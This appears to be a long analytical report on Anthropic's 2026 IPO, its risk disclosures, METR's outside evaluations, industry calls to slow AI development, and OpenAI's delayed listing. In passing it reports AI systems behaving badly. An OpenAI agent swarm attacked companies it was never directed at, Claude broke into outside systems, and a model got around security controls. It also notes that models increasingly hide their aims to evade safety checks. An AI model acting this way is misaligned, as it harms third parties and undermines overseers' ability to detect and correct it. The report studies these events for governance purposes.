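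Hubinger's support carried more weight than a departing employee's criticism alone, because he still held a senior post and spoke weeks before his employer tried to sell shares. Coxon was milder about his colleagues than his public statement suggests. The State of AI reports that he called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep moving.

### What outside evaluators could see and publish

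In mid-August, Anthropic had published its own assessment of the danger, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July. The report raised the company's rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block such misuse.

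Anthropic argues for the "low" rating on the grounds that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, harm from the faults it knows about should be small, severe unknown faults are very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably limit the damage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October, six days before the public S-1.

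METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less trust in Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic's business depends on releasing more capable models.

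For this review, METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but in the end it removed nothing. By then it had offered METR better terms for later work. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get company computers, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings but can still redact confidential information.

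Anthropic used that remaining power in the first results, released on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR could still tell readers that evidence was missing, and it described the withheld material in general terms.

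METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

The finding mattered to investors as well as to people worried about safety, because using AI to build better AI is central to Anthropic's business plan. The road show began five days later. Investors could read METR's conclusion but not most of the evidence. Such secrecy is hard to avoid when the best evidence of danger would also help competitors.

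Closer access does not fully solve this problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports outside evaluators but argues that no settled methods yet exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. METR has to use its own judgement instead of public rules like those a financial auditor applies, and other researchers cannot properly check that judgement if the evidence stays private.

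### How the prospectus turned these events into risk factors

The S-1 was a less comfortable place for Anthropic to discuss such dangers. After Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the company's lawyers would describe a possible end of civilisation to investors. Their description appeared on 26 October in the risk factors, which filled about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages.

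Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. It also warned that more autonomous models might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, so the company warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic added that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, in part by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

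The company also warned that a catastrophe could exceed what any one insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Risk factors describe only the losses that reach investors, which could be the smaller part of the total. Suppose an accident caused $1 trillion of damage and a court held Anthropic responsible. The company had about $264 billion of liquidity after the IPO. Shareholders could lose their whole investment but would owe nothing more, so most of the cost would fall on the victims.

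Anthropic told investors that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also reports that the risks in the filing include possible nationalisation and Amodei's reputation.

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh both the probability and the size of the effect, so a disaster can be material even if the company thinks it very unlikely. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% chance of an accident that wiped out its entire value is an expected loss of $15 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's third-quarter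 revenue.

Human extinction fits this test badly because it would destroy every other investment too, so nobody would have a reason to buy a different stock, and no one would be left to sue. Smaller failures matter more to the share price. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that rogue AI is better understood as an operational risk that grows as models get more freedom and more access to real systems, and that it can lead to lawsuits or tighter regulation.

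Risk factors inform buyers and also protect the issuer. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a material error or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Claude caused a disaster and the shares collapsed, Anthropic could reply that it had warned investors of that specific risk. It needs specific warnings more than an established listed company does, because the statutory protection for forecasts does not cover IPOs. Courts may still excuse an optimistic statement in a prospectus if it comes with clear, specific warnings.

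This protection is limited, because courts have found that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Claude had broken into outside systems months before the filing, so warning only that it might do so would have been a weak defence.

### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Nolan calls Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz concluded from the same filing that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and impersonally, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and tries to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal business.

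The two verdicts are partly compatible, since Nolan compares the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz compares it with the scale of the danger. The filing is certainly unusual compared with other prospectuses. The State of AI adds that frankness used to have few drawbacks for Anthropic, because talk of existential risk helped it stand out as the careful AI company, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability. But a company mostly incurs that liability by leaving risks out. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to include extinction whether or not its managers wanted to be candid, so the warning alone is weak evidence of candor.

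Anthropic's warnings about misaligned models were specific in ways that could hurt sales. The company said that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives and that it might become less able to check them. Few companies tell customers such things about their own products. These admissions are also consistent with METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

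Mowshowitz has the better case on extinction. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, but a reader would not guess that from "could pose", which would also be true of a one-in-a-million chance. Lawyers can fairly object that nobody knows how to calculate such a number and that a personal estimate doesn't belong in a prospectus. Still, fear of lawsuits would normally push a company towards stronger warnings, so where Anthropic's wording is milder than its chief executive's, the desire to sell shares is probably part of the reason.

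Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety, and the company's actions in 2026 give this view some support. In the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, temporarily stopped developing most new features, and froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Investors had a financial interest in knowing that it might do so again.

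## Why were AI leaders calling for a slowdown while Anthropic went public?

The heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development in the autumn of 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and they feared that safety work could not keep up. Anthropic's business plan relies on the same acceleration. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was therefore asking governments to restrain the whole industry while his company asked investors to fund its part in the race. The two requests can be consistent, since a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, but this argument is also convenient for the company in the lead.

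### From a staff petition to the chief executives

On 4 June, three days after submitting its draft S-1, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

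Later that month, employees across the industry signed a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at first and eventually 1,386. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the best-known staff signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues.

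The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they specified no trigger, duration or penalty. The industry was not united. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

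Amodei went further on 12 September, the day before Business Insider reported that Anthropic had chosen Nasdaq. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

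The essay proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

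Amodei's rivals endorsed the idea within nine hours. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman then agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these replies included a date or a number, so the four men had endorsed a principle without promising to delay any model.

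### A pause, a slower pace, an inspector or a law

The proposals would have very different effects on a company, though public debate often treated them all as calls to stop. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US is serious about a deal.

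| Proposal | What changes for the company | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | It stops developing more capable models | Lifland's plan; Senator Bernie Sanders's push for a compulsory pause |
| Slower pace | It keeps developing but leaves more time for safety work | Amodei's September essay, endorsed by Altman, Musk and Hassabis |
| Outside evaluation | Outsiders check its safety work, at whatever speed it moves | Anthropic's agreement with METR |
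| Legal limit | A government can delay or block a model | Amodei's proposals for legislation in November |

A company can accept evaluators without slowing its training, and vice versa. *Coordinated pausing*, an older paper by Alaga and Schuett, links the two by proposing that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and respond to a failed test with a coordinated pause. The July signatories wanted a similar option but did not specify what would trigger it.

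Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Current models show deception and cheating that researchers can study. In the September essay Amodei estimated that even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

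### "Closing the loop" as a business plan

In the prospectus, Anthropic calls using AI to build better AI "closing the loop." The company has its current model write code and run experiments for the next one, which is then better at the same work. The loop closes as people do less of that work.

Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, and each model doubles the speed of research on its successor. The next four models would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or less than two years instead of four. In practice, limited computing power and slow experiments would reduce the gain. Faster progress attracts investors, but it worries safety researchers because even half this acceleration would leave much less time to study each model before the next one arrived.

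In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On this reading, Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but will carry out the rest of the pacing plan only if the whole industry does. This matches Amodei's essay, in which he promised only the evaluators unilaterally. Investors who read both documents would have found little contradiction, though the emphasis differed greatly.

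Anthropic added a sharper warning to its S-1 on 2 November. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company said it had previously noticed a large increase in the speed of its own research only after it had happened. It expected that its next generation of models might soon reach its responsible scaling policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which no existing model had reached. Three days later, METR published doubts about the July models that raised similar concerns.

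The company also told investors that it did not intend to let Claude design leading models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering writing this into its policy. Anthropic would still be free to automate most of the work, as long as people supervised and understood it.

### Why each company may refuse to slow down alone

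Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races ahead, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that races also makes a disaster more likely, and this extra risk costs A and B 20 each.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

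If B slows down, A earns 60 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 10 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and B faces the same choice. So both race and earn 10 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI labs in July.

In this example, any government fine above 10 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both companies. This is why an executive can sincerely ask for a legal limit while refusing to slow down without one. Embedded evaluators leave the payoffs unchanged but let each company see whether the other is keeping its word. That matters because the companies face the same choice with every new model and can respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too.

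The excuse fails if the extra risk from a company's own racing reduced its payoff by more than 30, because it would then do better to slow down even while its rival raced. The company's leaders would have to believe that the danger they added outweighed the market they would lose. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe as high as Amodei does might well believe that. The usual reply is that slowing down hardly reduces the danger if another company builds the same model a few months later. This reply is weaker for Anthropic than for a company far behind, because the leader's pace affects how hard the others push.

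The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. A disaster could harm the public far more than it would harm the developers, so a choice that makes sense for both companies can still be terrible for everyone else.

China makes the problem harder, since a US law cannot impose fines on a Chinese laboratory. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. If that lead is nine months, a slowdown limited to American companies can gain at most nine months, less than the year or two he hoped for. He supports stricter controls on chip exports to lengthen the lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. According to a headline in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China dismissed the campaign as a "Cold War tactic".

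### Why the companies could not simply agree

Competition law makes the cooperative outcome in the table difficult to reach. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without a detailed inquiry into their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A joint promise to delay the release of better models looks like an agreement to restrict output.

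A safety motive may not make such a promise legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful.

Amodei asked the government in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the public exchange of 12 September, and that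 they accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may lobby for regulation.

The plaintiffs will need more than Amodei's essay and three rivals' praise for it to prove an agreement, because competitors can share an opinion without making one. Still, the suit shows that saying more carries legal risk. The natural way out of the dilemma is for one company to announce that it will slow down if the others do, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, has brought cases over invitations of that kind, even when no rival accepted.

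The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, questioned competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a special exemption but wanted official guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure Anthropic about the government but would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. They can share test methods, for instance, without promising anything about release dates.

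A broader exemption had poor prospects. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt in Congress, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new rules and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation altogether, but the White House later used its Accord on Super Intelligence to advocate outside evaluation similar to what Amodei wanted.

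### What an executive may say around an IPO

Securities law left Amodei freer to discuss the dangers of AI than to discuss Anthropic's sales. A policy essay that never mentions the shares is unlikely to count as gun-jumping. An SEC rule also protects most statements a company makes more than 30 days before its public filing, if they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them circulating later. Amodei published the September essay 44 days before the S-1.

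The more lasting limit is that executives' public statements must be consistent with the prospectus. If an executive publicly warns of a grave danger to the business and the prospectus omits it, investors can later quote the warning against the company. Amodei therefore could not warn of runaway AI in September and have Anthropic leave that risk out of the prospectus in October. The same duty discourages executives from promising a slowdown they do not expect to carry out, because investors may rely on the promise.

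A listed company must also release important news to all investors at the same time. In 2012, Reed Hastings, then head of Netflix and now Anthropic's lead independent director, announced a viewing record on a personal Facebook page. After investigating, the SEC said that companies could use social media for such news if they had told investors where to look.

These rules became relevant on 30 November, eleven days after the first trade, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model until at least January. Lifland puts the delay at six weeks, which implies that training was originally due to start around the time of the IPO or soon after. If managers had already decided on the delay when the registration took effect on 18 November, and the delay was material, buyers could argue that the prospectus should have mentioned it. The date of the decision is not public.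 In early December buyers could not have claimed much, because damages under section 11 depend on losses below the offer price and the shares were well above it.

### What Anthropic did without waiting for its rivals

Amodei said the postponement was a precaution, not a response to a security incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. That wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

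Anthropic had now gone beyond evaluators without an industry agreement, so Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 no longer described everything it was willing to do alone. But the steps were small. Lifland's group estimated their effect with a model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
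| A 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the ones for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In the same model, postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

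A short wait may be more useful as a trial than as a way of slowing AI development. Anthropic can learn which uses of a model count as research on its successor and whether staff follow the rule, and a legislature could then require a longer wait. The wait also seems to cost Anthropic little money, since it restricts the company's own research but not sales to customers.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already delayed some training in September after a model got around its security controls. Both companies had shown that they could stop some work for a few weeks without an agreement, but not that they would accept a delay long enough to make them fall behind competitors.

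### Hypocrisy, marketing and moats

After the July petition, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they refused, it would show that the campaign was an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own benefit.

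The payoff table is a partial answer to this charge. It isn't hypocritical to want a rule for everyone but decline to follow it alone if acting alone achieves little, just as a person can favour higher taxes without sending the government extra money. But this defence applies only to steps that require a real sacrifice, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic waited until after its IPO to adopt a 14-day delay that places little burden on it. The company may have needed time to work out the details or preferred not to unsettle investors during the sale, and the public evidence fits either explanation.

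Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that this works better for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its own safety standards remain far too low. Whether the strategy reduces risk overall depends on which of these two effects is stronger, which nobody has measured.

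Other critics think the warnings serve as marketing, since a company whose AI might soon improve itself sounds like a good investment. Anthropic invited this suspicion by telling investors in its amended S-1 that the threshold could be near. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for restraint while Anthropic was preparing its IPO, winning the AI race and reportedly promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

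The timing doesn't establish Amodei's motives. He says he was working on AI risk by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and many of the July signatories worked for companies with no IPO under way. The September essay also led to a lawsuit against Anthropic and open hostility from the president and the FTC's chairman, which were serious drawbacks if the aim was publicity. Even if the warnings were sincere, however, they may still have attracted investors to Anthropic.

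The suspicion that a slowdown would protect incumbents deserves more weight. Trump administration officials called the request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei presented this as a benefit, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

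Regulation can have a similar effect. If safety rules cost each developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them at its third-quarter pace, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. A law can avoid much of this harm by covering only the most capable models, and Amodei's proposals concern frontier AI. But his proposals would still burden a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic.

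### The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress

Anthropic's draft legislation is better evidence of what the company wanted than its executives' essays are. On 16 October, ten days before the public S-1, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

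Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, so a developer might be able to choose a lenient one. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials thought a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster within two years, many people would consider that an excellent reason to hold it back, but a court could easily find the disaster neither likely enough nor close enough. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

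The draft was also weaker than Amodei's own earlier position. By July he had floated an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which could test leading models and halt a dangerous release. In November he again took a stronger line than the draft:

| Issue | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No licence needed | Government agencies or organisations they license |
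| Blocking a model | Only if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The government, through a defined administrative process, if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
| What the government can block | A model | Commercial releases, and training or use inside the company |
| State laws | Some overridden | States free to go further in most areas |

Amodei also wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on state laws and liability.

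The draft is easier to explain if Anthropic simply wanted rules it could accept. It fits poorly with the theory that the company wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors, because light federal rules and weaker state laws would have helped new companies too. The November essay suggests that public criticism moved Anthropic's chief executive towards stricter rules. But an essay commits the company to much less than a bill does, and the revised text will show whether Anthropic is prepared to lobby for the powers that Amodei described.

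## Why did OpenAI hold back from listing?

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft a week after Anthropic, but on 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety. Safety probably doesn't explain why OpenAI first leaned towards 2027 in June, when the reported reasons were price and the state of the market. It could explain why Altman later ruled out 2026, which the finance chief had still left open in August. But OpenAI also had heavy losses and unsettled revenue figures, and those alone might have kept it private until 2027.

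### From the March funding round to a 2027 date

OpenAI had removed its main corporate obstacle to listing before 2026. It started as a nonprofit and later added a company that capped investors' returns, and stakes in that company would have been hard to sell to the public. In October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

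Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). On 8 June OpenAI confirmed that it had submitted a draft S-1 (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, 2026), but it gave no size, terms or timetable for the offering (CNA, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). It was the third large AI developer preparing to list, after SpaceX and Anthropic, and the least valuable of the three, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

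Investors expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to list in 2026. But on 25 June, 17 days after OpenAI's announcement, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, writes that a top consideration was SpaceX's IPO, after which SpaceX's shares jumped and then quickly fell. According to other reports that month, Altman had refused to list sooner at a lower valuation and wanted $1 trillion, about 17% above the valuation at which investors had bought shares in March.

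Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told all staff on 19 August that the company "will be a public company in 2027" and might list sooner if business kept going well, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). 金融界's *消息称OpenAI首席财务官告知员工：公司最迟将于2027年上市* (2026), relaying CNBC, adds that Friar called an IPO a milestone and another form of fundraising. She said the March funding gave OpenAI plenty of flexibility, and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first.

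### What Altman said in September

Altman told Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, in an interview that this "would be an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety, and that OpenAI felt no pressure to hurry. Asked whether he meant 2027, he replied, "I would say not 2026." He said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together, and added, "I'm happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

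Business Insider's account, which 华尔街见闻 relayed in Chinese, was slightly different. It said OpenAI would not list for now because of the controversy over whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Altman himself spoke mostly about work that OpenAI and others still had to do. He also discussed extinction in the interview. When asked whether there was a 10% chance of it, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

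Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the listing date had been 2027 for months while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety. Stan concludes that the delay was not news, though the safety explanation may still be true. But in September Altman did rule out an early listing, which had still been possible in August.

Securities law may also have shaped his answer. OpenAI had a draft under review, so the gun-jumping rules gave him good reason not to talk about what its shares were worth. His silence about price in September is therefore weak evidence that price had stopped mattering.

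His stated reason is hard to test. He said OpenAI would list when the business was ready and the moment was right for society, and almost any date could satisfy those conditions. The reason would be more convincing if OpenAI had named a safety step it must complete first, or if it turned down a chance to list at a good price when its accounts were in order.

### Was OpenAI waiting for a better price?

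In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to the Financial Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. That was much more than the $1 trillion valuation Altman had reportedly wanted in June, and the Nasdaq-100 had not yet reached its October peak. If price had been the only obstacle, September should have been a good time to publish the S-1.

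OpenAI was asking private investors to buy only about 2% of the company, and in an IPO it would have had to find buyers for much more. It had trouble selling even that much privately. By the end of October the company had cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and some investors reduced their commitments when the deadline came, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved.

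OpenAI's asking price was higher relative to revenue than Anthropic's. It was about 25 times OpenAI's run-rate revenue in September, while Anthropic's IPO price was about 21 times its run-rate revenue for the same month. Anthropic was also much closer to breaking even.

If AI shares recover and OpenAI files publicly soon afterwards, with the safety work Altman described still unfinished, price was probably the main reason it waited.

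### Losses, cash and unsettled accounts

The figures below show how OpenAI would have looked to investors next to Anthropic. OpenAI's figures come from press reports and Anthropic's from SEC filings, according to Radar Digital. The two companies count some cloud sales differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look somewhat larger.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, spring 2026 | $852 billion (March) | $965 billion (May) |
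| Valuation, autumn 2026 | $1.25 trillion (private round, still open on 1 December) | $1.5 trillion (IPO price, 18 November) |
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Run-rate revenue, September | about $50 billion | about $71 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | about $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Control | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all directors | A trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote |
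| IPO status, early December | Confidential draft since 8 June; listing planned for the first half of 2027 | Trading on Nasdaq since 19 November |

OpenAI's third-quarter loss was nearly 24 times Anthropic's and probably larger than OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026. Second-quarter revenue was 18% above the first quarter's, so the first half brought in about $12.4 billion, leaving $22.6 billion for the second half. Unless sales fall in the fourth quarter, third-quarter revenue was at most $11.3 billion. OpenAI would then have lost at least $1.19 for each dollar of revenue, compared with about three cents for Anthropic.

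Losses on that scale give a company a reason to list, because it needs more money, but they also make its prospectus less attractive to investors. The Information estimated that OpenAI could burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The $122 billion from March would cover both years if investors paid all of it in time, so Friar's claim to have plenty of room was reasonable. Private funding made it possible for OpenAI to wait, but doesn't explain why it wanted to.

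Weak demand for OpenAI's new funding round in the autumn offers a way to test whether the company delayed its listing for safety. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by early November, and the Financial Times gave the same figure on 1 December. A company that delays for safety should stay private even when private money becomes scarce, at least as long as it can pay its bills. If OpenAI hurries to list because it cannot fill the round, its access to cash was determining the timing.

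The explanation that received the least attention is that OpenAI wasn't ready to list, and its revenue figures give this some support. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that the company told investors in September that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. The other evidence fits the lower figure, not the earlier one of nearly $70 billion. OpenAI says its run-rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, which implies at most about $29 billion at the end of June, not far above four times its second-quarter revenue. Friar's slides in August showed growth of 35% since the end of June, to roughly $40 billion, and CNBC reported about the same.

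Private investors can complain about such a revision, and according to Landymore some were frustrated by how opaque the company's finances were. A mistake of that size in a registration statement could lead to lawsuits under section 11. OpenAI had also just lost its head of revenue, Denise Dresser, after eight months. Its finance team had good reason to want more time, though none of this shows that its audited accounts were unreliable, since they don't include run-rates.

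OpenAI's confidential drafts could settle much of this once they become public with its S-1. If OpenAI sent the SEC revised drafts through the summer and stopped after Altman's interview, that would fit a decision in September. If it stopped in June or July, it made the decision before it gave the safety explanation. The SEC's comment letters should later show whether SEC staff objected to OpenAI's accounts.

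### Corporate structure and lawsuits

Altman himself brought up OpenAI's structure, telling Fortune that the company had "put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time" because it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He presented the structure as a protection, though bankers might have seen it as an obstacle to a sale.

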